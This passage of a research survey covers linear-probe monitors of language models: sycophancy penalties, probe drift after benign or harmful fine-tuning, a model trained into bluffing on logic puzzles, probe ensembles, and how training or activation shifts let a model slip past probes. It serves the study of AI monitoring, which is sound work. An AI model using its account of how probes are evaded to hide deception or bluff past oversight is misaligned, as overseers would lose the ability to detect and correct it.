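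In all these experiments, every comparison pairs a truthful answer with a deceptive one, and the simulated labellers ignore everything else about an answer's quality. Real preference data rarely isolates honesty this way.

### Sycophancy and the limits of labelling

An earlier experiment had given a more hopeful result. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, put the probe inside the reward model. They trained it on about 400 examples to recognise sycophantic answers from the reward model's own activations, and subtracted its score from the reward:

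new reward = R − λS

where R is the original reward, S the sycophancy score and λ the weight of the penalty. They then had a language model write up to 32 comments on a poem and kept the one with the highest reward.

The measure of sycophancy was the gap between how often the comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem and how often they did when the user claimed to dislike it. Choosing from more comments widened this gap with the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but narrowed it with the penalty. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

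This shows that the probe's score can pick out less sycophantic answers, but it is a weak test of evasion because the language model's weights never changed. The model couldn't learn what the probe misses from one poem and use that on the next. Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs allowed that kind of learning, which led to evasion when the detectors were weaker.

Fel and colleagues later found a different limit when they studied sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B, which becomes much more sycophantic during DPO. Removing the 30,000 preference pairs that a sycophancy probe ranked highest reduced the trained model's sycophancy only slightly. In most of the preference data, the preferred answer comes from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model. A judge model found signs of sycophancy in less than 1% of the data, and more often in the rejected answers.

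The likely reason is that the large Qwen model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one, and training on many pairs passes on this difference even though it is hardly visible in any single pair. Better labels can't remove a trait that neither labellers nor probes can find in the answers. Fel and colleagues had more success when they penalized how strongly the model's preference between two answers depended on its sycophancy direction. This kept sycophancy near its pre-DPO level while preserving most of the capability gains. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly trained linear probe still separated sycophantic from other answers perfectly.

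## Do probes stop working when nobody trains against them?

Probes can stop working even when nobody trains against them. Developers go on training models for unrelated reasons, such as teaching them to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or handle a customer's data. This training doesn't reward a low probe score, but it changes the weights and therefore the activations. In most experiments so far, a frozen probe has kept ranking bad examples above good ones after such training, but its old threshold has failed much more often than its ranking.

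### Ranking failure and threshold failure

After training, a frozen probe may no longer rank the two classes correctly. It may still rank them correctly but no longer separate them at the old threshold, as in the earlier example where every score fell by 3. Or both the ranking and the threshold may still work.

On a fixed set of labelled texts, the frozen probe's AUROC shows how well it still ranks positive texts above negative ones, and its recall and false positive rate at the old threshold show whether that threshold is still usable.

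If two classes start very far apart, AUROC can stay high even after training removes most of the gap between their average scores. For Gaussian classes, a gap of 8 within-class standard deviations gives an AUROC of 1.000, and removing 62% of that gap lowers it only to 0.98. Researchers who start from a near-perfect probe therefore need to report the gap as well.

A refitted probe can mislead too, because refitting changes the probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone*, which studies models that tell allies the truth and deceive rivals, compares a frozen and a refitted truth probe on one version of the prompt. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies. Tested on the same conversations with rivals, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080, so the apparent reversal came from the refitting.

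### A model rewarded for bluffing

The most dramatic threshold failure comes from Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles. Their model, Qwen2.5-3B, should answer either "derivable" with a proof or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow from the puzzle's facts and rules. The reward is 1 for a valid proof, b for "derivable" without a valid proof, r for "underivable" with a correct list, and 0 for "underivable" with a faulty list.

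When the statement does not follow, answering "derivable" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the list is correct, which happens with probability p, so it earns p·r on average. At the start of training, p was 0.77. In the ten runs that collapsed into bluffing, p·r started at between 40% and 95% of b. The share of underivable puzzles answered honestly fell from 99% in the original model to at most 1% in the collapsed models.

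Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a logistic regression probe on layer 27 at the last token of the prompt. A score above zero means "derivable", and the probe was initially 99% accurate. After the collapse, underivable puzzles scored between +2 and +13 on average, depending on the run, and derivable ones between +22 and +27. The probe still tended to score derivable puzzles higher, but a cutoff at zero classified most puzzles of both kinds as derivable. In the worst run, the probe's accuracy was 50.8%, about the same as guessing, although its AUROC was 0.916. Probes refitted to the collapsed models were 97.5–98.8% accurate.

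In runs where the model ended up honest, including some where it had bluffed heavily along the way, the original probe was still 91–99.6% accurate at its old cutoff. These runs used the same algorithm for about as many steps as the others, so the amount of training does not explain the difference.

The probe detects whether a statement follows from the puzzle, so its high AUROC is evidence that a bluffing model still represents the right answer, but not that the model intends to deceive anyone.

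The probe may not measure derivability alone, either. Before the reinforcement learning, the model answered almost every puzzle correctly, so "the statement follows" and "the model is about to answer derivable" were nearly the same label. A probe fitted on such data could detect both. This would explain why the scores of the underivable puzzles moved towards the model's new answer but stayed distinct from the scores of the derivable ones. Fitting a probe on puzzles that the original model got wrong would help separate the two.

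### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a chat model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models also stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted linear probes on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then applied the frozen probes to 138 fine-tuned versions of those models.

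Three of the training sets contained general or coding instructions, and the other two contained mathematics and medical questions. Each run lasted 200 steps, or 1,600 examples, and most used LoRA. The rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions, and was 91.7% in one.

The researchers read the activations at the two positions where Zhao and colleagues had found representations of harmfulness and refusal. In every version, the probe at the last token of the request still almost always ranked harmful requests above harmless ones (AUROC of at least 0.9987), and the old threshold missed at most 3% of harmful requests.

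The activations at this token had still moved. In the versions that refused less, the typical shift was 0.54 times the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations. A shift of that size straight towards the harmless average would have passed the midpoint, so most of the movement must have been in directions the probe ignores.

The results were different at the last token of the chat formatting, just before the answer begins. The probe still ranked the requests well, with an AUROC of at least 0.981, but in the versions that refused less, the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. Harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had stayed where they were. The drift also spread the scores out more, and the probe kept a median of only 38% of its original class separation, compared with 87% where refusal had survived.

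The requests a model went on to answer had moved furthest. They were at 0.39 on a scale where the original harmless average is 0 and the harmful average is 1, while the requests the model still refused were at 0.62.

Some of the drift is unrelated to safety. Cao and colleagues also froze a probe that detects whether a request is longer than usual. At the end of the formatting, this probe kept 72% of its separation where refusal had survived and 58% where refusal had weakened. Refitting the harmfulness probe raised its separation from 38% to 67% of the original, so the old direction had become partly outdated, but the two classes had also moved closer together.

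The probe at the end of the request is more stable, but even before fine-tuning it caught only 27–51% of harmful requests from other sources, while the probe at the end of the formatting caught 97–99%. However, the probe at the end of the formatting also flagged 47–83% of harmless requests written to look harmful, compared with 1–6% for the other probe. A developer may have to choose between a threshold that keeps working after fine-tuning and one that catches unfamiliar harmful requests.

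Fine-tuning on harmful examples can also make a probe's existing threshold inaccurate. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that frozen probes kept an AUROC of 0.75–0.995 across 72 measurements, but the old threshold was at most 60% accurate in 49 of them. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts only partly fixed this.

### Training on false documents

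The largest loss of ranking occurred in a truth probe. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) gave the chat models Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B four different quirks, such as a habit of promoting themselves. They did this by training the models on invented documents that describe an alternative reality, a common method of changing what a model believes. They had fitted their truth probes on the unmodified models, using 1,600 plain statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts.

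The probe's ranking of plain statements changed little. Qwen's AUROC fell from 1.000 to between 0.968 and 0.985, depending on the quirk. The starting value is inflated because it was measured on the probe's own training data. On types of statement left out of the fitting, the average was 0.947. AUROC fell more in the chat format, where the average with one system prompt dropped from 0.966 to 0.871. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model that the researchers gave only one quirk, AUROC on plain statements stayed at 1.000.

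On Qwen, the probe became much worse at separating real people, companies and things from fictional or made-up ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65. On Llama, its AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

The fall on Qwen may not be a failure of the probe. The training also made Qwen more inclined to treat fiction as real. After training, it gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. If Qwen now believes the company is real, a truth probe should score that claim higher, and the labels no longer match the model's beliefs.

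Two results count against this explanation. Llama's answers blurred the line between real and made-up entities about as much as Qwen's did, yet its probe's ranking hardly changed. Qwen's probe scores also changed differently from its answers. Made-up entities became more believable in the answers, but the probe's estimates for them rose only from 45% to 50%, while its estimates for real entities fell from 76% to 60%. Refitting a probe to the trained model would show whether the distinction had moved to a different direction or become weaker.

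The drop in AUROC also depended on how the model learned the documents. Nutter and colleagues trained an adapter on the pretrained model and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model, which they call grafting. Grafting produced just as strong a belief in the invented entities, but Qwen's AUROC for separating real from fictional entities fell only to 0.75.

Further training could also repair the ranking. Teaching the directly trained Qwen models to conceal their quirks raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.75 with one method and to 0.91, above the original value, with another. A developer who tests a probe at only one stage could therefore misjudge how well it works at the next.

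### Rotation after ordinary training

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a much larger rotation than in the successor models described earlier. It compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained with GRPO, using 400 prompts. The probes detected whether a prompt asks for reasoning or for the recall of a fact, which is not a safety property. Directions fitted separately to the two models had an average cosine of 0.45 (an angle of about 63°), and the lowest cosine at any layer was 0.17. Refitted probes still had an AUROC of 1.00.

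The comparison does not include the original probe's score on the trained model, so it is unclear whether that probe would have failed. If the class averages start 6 standard deviations apart, a 63° rotation leaves an AUROC of about 0.97 under the Gaussian formula. The prompts were also easy to separate, and a classifier that only counted words reached 0.99.

Tsatsos found almost no change in the reinforcement-learning models he checked. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models' activations, so he excluded these models as too weak a test. Matching activations in Nabi's pair differed more, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.76 overall and 0.49 at the last layer.

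Differences in the amount of reinforcement learning may account for some of this contrast. Nabi did not train the second model, so any other training that separates it from the first would add to the measured rotation. The scale of the activations could also matter. Nabi's formulas use unscaled activations, while Tsatsos rescaled them before comparing directions because a few very large coordinates dominate the raw values. For one pair of models, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts.

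Much of the rotation is probably not specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". In the models trained on a stronger model's outputs, these control directions rotated about as much as the safety direction. Harmfulness directions fitted at 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B show a similar pattern. They are alike within each stage of training, and one of the largest changes comes at the start of instruction tuning. The directions for violence, privacy and other kinds of harm change almost together.

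Here too, thresholds got worse more than rankings did. On the base models, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the models trained on a stronger model's outputs, the same probes flagged 38–68%, even though their AUROC was about the same. A threshold can also fail without any training. When Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in his first test set, it caught only 19–34% of those in a second set. A developer who compares old scores on one dataset with new scores on another could easily mistake the difference between the datasets for drift.

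### What separates the stable cases from the unstable ones

| Experiment | Model and training | Frozen probe's ranking | Old threshold | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottman and Oblomkov, collapsed runs | Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO that pays for bluffs | AUROC 0.92–0.99 | Misreads 55–98% of underivable puzzles | 97.5–98.8% accurate |
| Cao and colleagues, end of request | Eight chat models, benign fine-tuning | AUROC at least 0.9987 | Misses at most 3% of harmful requests | Full separation |
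| Same, end of formatting, weakened refusal | Same | AUROC at least 0.981 | Misses a median of 39% | 67% of the separation |
| Nutter and colleagues, real and fictional entities | Qwen3-14B, false documents | AUROC from 0.84 to 0.65 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Same | Llama-3.3-70B, false documents | AUROC from 0.84 to 0.82 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Tsatsos | Four base models, chat training or a stronger model's outputs | AUROC changes by −0.011 to +0.027 | More false alarms after training on a stronger model's outputs | Slightly better than the old probe |
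| Nabi | Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | Not reported | Not reported | AUROC 1.00 |

How far activations move is a poor predictor of whether a probe keeps working. In the benign fine-tuning experiments, activations at the end of the request moved a long way without affecting the probe. Updating all the weights weakened refusal more than LoRA did, but it still left the separation there intact.

A better predictor of whether a probe will keep working is whether training changed a behaviour that was correlated with the probe's labels, as refusal is with harmfulness. A probe that reads the activations just before the answer can easily pick up what the model is about to do, and its scores then change with that behaviour even if the model still recognises the property. Across all 138 fine-tuned models, larger rises in harmful compliance went with less remaining separation at the end of the formatting (correlation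 −0.87), but there was no such relationship at the end of the request.

This explanation fits the bluffing and refusal experiments, but it doesn't easily cover the false documents. There the probe read plain statements that the model was not about to answer, and its ranking still got worse on Qwen. The bluffing experiment also used only one token position. If the explanation is right, a probe placed earlier in the puzzle, before the model settles on a verdict, should keep its cutoff better, provided the model has already worked out the answer by then.

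Drift can appear before most of the change in behaviour. In the fine-tuning runs that ended with weakened refusal, the probe at the end of the formatting had lost half of its separation between the classes after 25 of the 200 steps. By then, harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. Tracking the separation could therefore have revealed early that the model was changing. But these figures don't establish that the drift caused the weaker refusals. That would take causal tests.

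### Blaming the penalty

A probe can get worse even when nobody trains against it. In the worst bluffing run, a probe's accuracy fell almost to chance with no probe in the reward. That drop is much larger than the one Fel and colleagues measured in the Countdown game, where they did use a detached probe as a penalty. So if a developer trains a model with a probe penalty and the probe gets worse, that alone doesn't show that the model has learned to evade the probe.

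The direction of the drift also doesn't show whether training against the probe caused it. After fine-tuning on harmless data, harmful requests scored closer to harmless ones, just as they would if the model had learned to evade the probe. If those runs had included a penalty, the researchers might well have attributed the drift to it.

A control run with the same data and number of updates but no penalty helps separate the penalty's effect from that of the rest of training. If scores on a fixed set of texts fall by 0.24 with the penalty and by 0.10 without it, the penalty accounts for about 0.14 of the drop. This estimate can be too low or too high because the two models may behave differently. For example, a penalty that stops a model from cheating also prevents any drift the cheating would have caused.

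Some of the earlier experiments meet this standard. Wong and colleagues can compare their penalised runs with the screened ones, which showed no drift. Fel and colleagues can compare their attached probe with the detached one on the same task. The rotation of up to 90° that Libon and colleagues measured is harder to interpret, because ordinary training also rotates directions.

Frozen probes for unrelated properties, as in the test with request length, provide another way to check for general drift. If a penalised model's deception probe loses much more separation than its length or topic probes, general drift is a less likely cause. The loss could still come from a change in behaviour. In the benign fine-tuning runs, which had no penalty, the harmfulness probe also lost more separation than the length probe wherever refusal weakened.

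## Do several probes leave less room than one?

A developer who doubts a single probe can fit several, but whether this helps depends on how the developer combines their scores. The average of several linear probes is itself a linear probe, so it ignores as many dimensions as one probe does. Flagging an activation whenever any probe fires shrinks the region that counts as safe, but even dozens of probes ignore most dimensions of the activation space. In experiments so far, extra probes made little difference to harmfulness and may have helped with honesty.

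### Combining the scores

Take K linear probes with scores sₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ. Their average is

(s₁ + … + s_K)/K = w̄·h + b̄

where w̄ is the average of the weight vectors and b̄ the average of the constants. Unless the weight vectors cancel out, the null space of w̄ has d − 1 dimensions, exactly as many as that of a single probe.

In two dimensions, let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), with both constants zero, so each probe's score is the matching coordinate of the activation. The activation (3, −4) scores 3 and −4, for an average of −0.5, so it counts as safe. The activation (−50, 49) has the same average. Any move along (1, −1) leaves the average unchanged, however high one probe's score gets.

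If the monitor instead flags an activation when either score is above zero, (3, −4) no longer passes. The safe region is now the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is positive. Averaging the scores leaves half the plane, as does using either probe alone. When any of K probes can flag an activation, the safe region is the intersection of K half-spaces.

Two independent probes capture any change in a two-dimensional space, but K independent probes in d dimensions leave d − K dimensions in which activations can change without affecting any probe's score. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so 64 independent probes leave 4,032.

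A constant shift can also get past all the probes at once. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, then for any number m there is a vector c with wₖ·c = −m for every k, and adding c lowers every score by m. In the two-dimensional example, adding (−3, −3) moves (2, 3) to (−1, 0), which both probes pass. However, extra probes make the necessary shift longer. If K probes have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 and each gives a score of 2, the shortest shift that lowers every score to 0 has length 2√K, which is 2 for one probe and 8 for sixteen.

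The stricter rule also raises more false alarms. If sixteen probes each flag 1% of benign texts and their errors are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. To bring the total back to 1%, the developer has to raise the thresholds until each probe flags about 0.06% of benign texts, and the higher thresholds enlarge the safe region again.

### Probes at right angles to each other

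Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a way to make a series of probes with perpendicular directions, called iterative null-space projection. They wanted to remove information such as gender from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in older language software. The procedure works like this:

1. Fit a linear classifier w₁ for the property.
2. Remove the component along w₁ from every vector, replacing h with h − (w₁·h/‖w₁‖²)·w₁. The first classifier now gives every vector the same score.
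3. Fit a new classifier w₂ on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

For a property with two values, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on embeddings of words with a male or female bias, and the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions carry information about gender.

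Fabien Roger got a similar result for truth in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a 2023 blog post. He used Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which fits a truth probe without labels by looking for a direction that assigns probabilities adding up to 1 to a statement and its negation. He ran it 20 times, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Average accuracy fell only slightly over all 20 probes.

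Roger then removed just one direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. New probes fitted after that, with or without labels, were only about 50% accurate, even though the earlier result looks like at least 20 separate signals for truth.

He uses an example to explain how both results can hold. Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1). The probe (1, 0) classifies all of them correctly. Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which the probe (0, 1) also classifies correctly. But removing the direction (1, 1) moves both points to (0, 0), so no probe can tell them apart. In n dimensions, the same construction gives n perfect, perpendicular probes for a single signal.

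Each round removes the probe's direction, which multiplies the gap between the class means by sin θ, where θ is the angle between the probe and the difference of the means. At 60°, 87% of the gap remains. A logistic regression probe often points well away from the difference of means because it also takes into account how the activations vary within each class. Removing the gap can therefore take many rounds, although projecting out the difference of means would remove it in one.

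*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this for gender. A single projection along the difference of means protected the embeddings from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) found a similar contrast for parts of speech in the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of the iterative method removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than guessing. The paper's own method, which makes the class means equal, removed 17 dimensions. The number of perpendicular probes that work is therefore a poor guide to how many separate signals a model has.

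### Copies of one signal or independent evidence?

Combining several probes should improve accuracy if their errors are independent. Three such probes, each 92% accurate, would reach 98% by majority vote. If they make the same mistakes, the vote stays at 92%. Roger didn't test this on his 20 probes. In the comments on his post, he predicted little gain, because a single fit with labels could already have found the best combined direction. A commenter replied that an average often does better on new data, where the probes' errors partly cancel.

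In another reply, one of the researchers behind CCS took the ablation result as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. He suspected that many different planes can separate two distant clusters in a high-dimensional space. I think this is the better reading of these experiments, although it would be stronger if someone had shown that the 20 probes misclassify the same statements.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) divided harmfulness into 55 categories, such as weapons, data theft and employment scams, to look for separate signals. For each category, they fitted a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten everyday instructions. The 55 directions were nearly the same. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their total squared length.

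Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction and fitted a second set of probes. These were also accurate, and a single direction accounted for at least 84% of their squared length. The researchers think each category may therefore have a more complex, non-linear representation. But the truth example shows that a second probe can be accurate without a second signal.

The close agreement between the 55 directions may also come partly from the data. If all the probes shared the same harmless prompts, any difference in style between those prompts and the harmful ones would have shifted every probe in the same direction. Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes had an average pairwise cosine of only 0.25, although they all measured one property in one model. If every pair had that cosine, a single direction would account for only about a third of the probes' total squared length. The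 spread of a set of probes depends on the training examples as well as on what the model represents.

Flagging a prompt when any of the 55 probes fired did not generalise well. Accuracy averaged 0.65 on harmful prompts and mathematics problems from other datasets, compared with 0.90 for the individual probes on held-out data similar to their training data. The combined probes in the early and late layers missed many of the harmful prompts.

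Probes may be more distinct when they use activations from different parts of the text. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) fits a harmfulness direction in two ways on four small chat models. One uses the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens, and the other uses the activation at the last token of the chat formatting. The two directions were about 73° apart, but each had an AUROC above 0.9 on the other's activations.

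Removing a direction mainly hurt detection on the kind of activations it came from. When Llorente-Saguer removed the direction from the prompt tokens and fitted a new one there, AUROC fell to 0.598 on average. The same test at the last token gave an AUROC of 0.780. But removing the last-token direction from activations pooled over the prompt changed AUROC by at most 0.02.

Other researchers use the last-token direction to remove refusal from models, so that probe may be detecting refusal while the other detects harmfulness. Detection from the prompt tokens also worked almost equally well in models without the refusal direction, with AUROC changing by at most 0.003. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two directions belong to separate features or are two views of the same one. The angle between them is hard to interpret, because taking the largest value of each coordinate can produce a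 vector that doesn't occur at any single token.

A second probe can help against evasion even if it reads a copy of the first probe's signal. Suppose the first probe reads the first coordinate of the activation and the second probe reads the second. Lies have the activation (1, 1), honest answers have (−1, −1), and training penalises only the first probe. If training moves the lies to (−1, 1), the first probe misses them but the second still catches them. More generally, if two probes have weights of length 1 and a cosine of 0.25, a shift against the first probe's direction lowers the second probe's score by a quarter as much as the first's. But training could also move the lies to (−1, −1), where both probes miss them, and it takes an experiment to find out which happens.

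### Ten toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz tested this by training their model against either one toxicity probe or ten. They held out two more probes during training and fitted two new ones afterwards.

The penalty came from one frozen probe in the supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments described earlier. When Wehner and Fritz used ten probes, they applied one at a time and cycled through them. They had also tried averaging the ten outputs and picking a probe at random for each batch. Across four penalty strengths, the share of toxic replies averaged 35% with cycling and 39% with each of the other two methods. Each run used only 100 test prompts, so these differences are weak grounds for preferring one method.

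For preference training, the unmodified model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred answer, and the one with the highest score became the rejected answer. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO. When they used ten probes, they averaged the probes' predicted probabilities. For comparison, they trained a model on pairs chosen by a toxicity classifier that reads only the text.

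The last three columns of the table give AUROC after training.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | None | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
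| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

In supervised training, the penalty lowered the training probes' AUROC by 0.032 with one probe and by 0.016 with ten, relative to the run without a penalty. The held-out probes' AUROC fell by 0.010 with one probe and 0.014 with ten. Retrained probes gained 0.015 after training against one probe and lost 0.001 after training against ten. Using ten probes halved the drop in AUROC for the training probes, but it didn't reduce the drop for the held-out probes or make the model less toxic.

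The DPO results look more favourable to the ensemble. Toxicity fell from 23% to about 15% with either one or ten probes, but held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.994 after training with ten probes and 0.938 after training with one. Training on the text classifier's choices reduced toxicity the most, and probes performed worst afterwards. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to distinguish the replies a probe prefers from those it rejects encourages the model to keep the features the probe uses.

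That may be right, but the evidence is weak. With DPO, no gradient passes through the probes, so there was little pressure to evade them. The sample also seems to be very small. If the AUROC figures come from the same 100 test prompts as the toxicity rates, the figure of 0.866 is based on 11 toxic replies and has a standard error of about 0.07. In that case, the differences between the DPO runs could be mostly noise.

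Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary if a developer can retrain the probes. Their supervised results support this, since retraining a single probe recovered all the performance lost during training. A held-out probe still has the practical advantage of needing no new labelled activations from the trained model.

### One probe or sixteen

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compared single probes with groups of probes that flag a token when any member does. The fitting method encourages the members to specialise, because no probe should flag the tokens of a benign answer, but each token of a harmful answer is assigned to a single probe, and only that probe has to flag it. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes, by contrast, all learned the same task from different samples.

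During training, the model's loss adds up the hinge losses of all K probes:

max(0, 1 + s₁) + … + max(0, 1 + s_K)

It reaches zero only when every score is −1 or lower. Some of the groups also had a non-linear boundary in the original activation space, because they first converted the activation h into features, ReLU(E·h + e), where E and e are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The K linear probes took those features as input.

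The number of probes mattered little for harmfulness. Libon and colleagues trained Mistral against groups of 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 updated non-linear probes. The trade-offs between safety and capability overlapped across group sizes, with 64 probes only slightly ahead, and a single linear probe did about as well.

The next table shows StrongREJECT scores on plain ClearHarm requests for one linear probe and for a non-linear group of sixteen probes. Lower scores are safer.

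| Probe during training | Mistral, one | Mistral, sixteen | Llama, one | Llama, sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Retrained | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Sixteen frozen probes worked no better than one, as we would expect if shifting all the activations can satisfy every probe. On Llama, sixteen probes did better than one when updated and worse when retrained from scratch. These results don't show a consistent benefit, since they come from 40 prompts and one run per setting. Refitting the probes made a far larger difference than adding more of them.

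Training against a group of probes may also have made later monitoring slightly harder. After training against an updated group, the AUROC of fresh linear probes was 0.02 lower on Mistral and 0.03 lower on Llama than after training against a single updated probe.

Using more probes per layer seemed to improve honesty. One linear probe per layer raised Qwen3-14B's MASK score from 0.47 to 0.63, while a group of non-linear probes per layer raised it to 0.70 and a group of linear probes to 0.75. The researchers trained against 16 layers at once, so even the "single probe" run used 16 probes.

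The gain from 0.63 to 0.75 is 12 of the 100 test items, a little under two standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent samples. Libon and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint on those same items. The five-item gap between the linear and non-linear groups could easily be due to chance. Dishonesty plausibly takes more varied forms than one direction can cover, but showing that several probes work better would require a repeat with other random seeds and a separate test set.

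### Where linear probes stop

Fitting more linear probes is useless when the classes have the same average activation. Belrose and colleagues proved that in this case, and only in this case, no linear predictor can do better than the best constant guess. The result holds for every convex loss, including hinge loss and the cross-entropy loss used in logistic regression.

The proof in one direction is short. A convex loss L is, on average over a class, at least as large as the loss at that class's average score (Jensen's inequality). If both classes have the average activation μ, their average score is w·μ + b in both cases. Therefore

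E[L(s, y)] ≥ E[L(w·μ + b, y)]

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, so no choice of w can improve on it.

For the other direction, start logistic regression at w = 0 with the best constant guess. If π is the share of positive examples, the gradient with respect to w is

−π(1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋)

Whenever the class means differ, a small step along μ₊ − μ₋ lowers the loss. *LEACE* uses the theorem to erase a property from activations by making the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average.

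The theorem concerns losses and doesn't fully carry over to accuracy or AUROC. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point this out for AUROC in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Suppose that 90% of harmful examples lie at +1 on some axis and 10% at −9, while 90% of benign examples lie at −1 and 10% at +9. Both classes average zero, so logistic regression settles on w = 0. But the rule "harmful if above zero" is 90% accurate, and position on the axis has an AUROC of 0.81. A fresh logistic regression probe that does no better than guessing is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, even about what a linear score could detect.

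Two groups with equal averages over a whole dataset can also differ within parts of it. He et al. used *LEACE* to remove information about chest tubes from numerical representations of chest X-rays, but among patients with the same diagnosis, classifiers could still detect who had a tube.

A non-linear probe may still succeed when the averages are equal, as in the earlier example of non-linear recoding. Suppose that, along a single axis h, harmful examples lie at +2 and −2 in equal numbers, and benign ones at +1 and −1. Both averages are zero, but h² is 4 for every harmful example and 1 for every benign one. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar result with real data. After the 35 rounds that reduced linear classifiers to 49.3% accuracy, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

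Two linear probes can solve the same example if the monitor flags an input when either probe fires. With scores h − 1.5 and −h − 1.5, one probe fires at +2, the other at −2, and neither fires at ±1. Averaging the scores gives −1.5 everywhere, so the average cannot distinguish between inputs. The "any" rule can detect things that no single linear probe can because the rule is non-linear.

Even several linear probes can't separate some sets of harmful examples from benign ones. The region that all the probes classify as safe is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the benign examples lie at ±2 on a line and the harmful ones at ±1, any safe region that includes all the benign examples also includes the harmful ones, however many probes the developer adds.

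Belrose and colleagues left open whether a model trained by gradient descent would learn to hide a property from linear probes in this way. A toy experiment from 2026 suggests that it can. The experimenter trained a small network on a numerical task that depended on a feature standing in for something like deception. The network had 12 blocks, a 64-dimensional residual stream and no attention. The training loss also penalised the network if a linear probe could read the feature after the second block. The experimenter refitted the probe every two steps, so a simple shift or rotation would not have evaded it.

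The network learned the task, but the feature became hard to read at the penalised layer. A newly trained logistic regression probe there reached an AUROC of only 0.62, although probes at later layers recovered the feature almost perfectly. The network's task error was about a third of the lowest error it could have reached by using the feature only in the first two blocks, so it must have kept using the feature after the penalised layer.

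In preliminary tests, networks trained against probes at several layers had a worse trade-off between task performance and hiding the feature than networks trained against a probe at one of those layers. This suggests that spreading probes across layers may be more useful than adding more probes at one layer, but no one has yet shown this effect in a language model.

The network in the toy task also could not perform well without using the feature that the probe penalised. The language models that Libon and colleagues trained could lower the probe loss by giving harmless or honest answers, and fresh probes continued to work on them. Fresh probes might stop working after a longer run on a task that rewarded the bad behaviour.

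## How can we measure what a probe ignores?

No single measure of what a probe ignores is enough on its own. Counting the dimensions the probe doesn't read is the simplest method but the least useful. Better measures test whether the unread part of an activation still contains the property the probe is meant to detect, and whether the model's behaviour depends on the direction the probe reads.

### Unread dimensions and unread information

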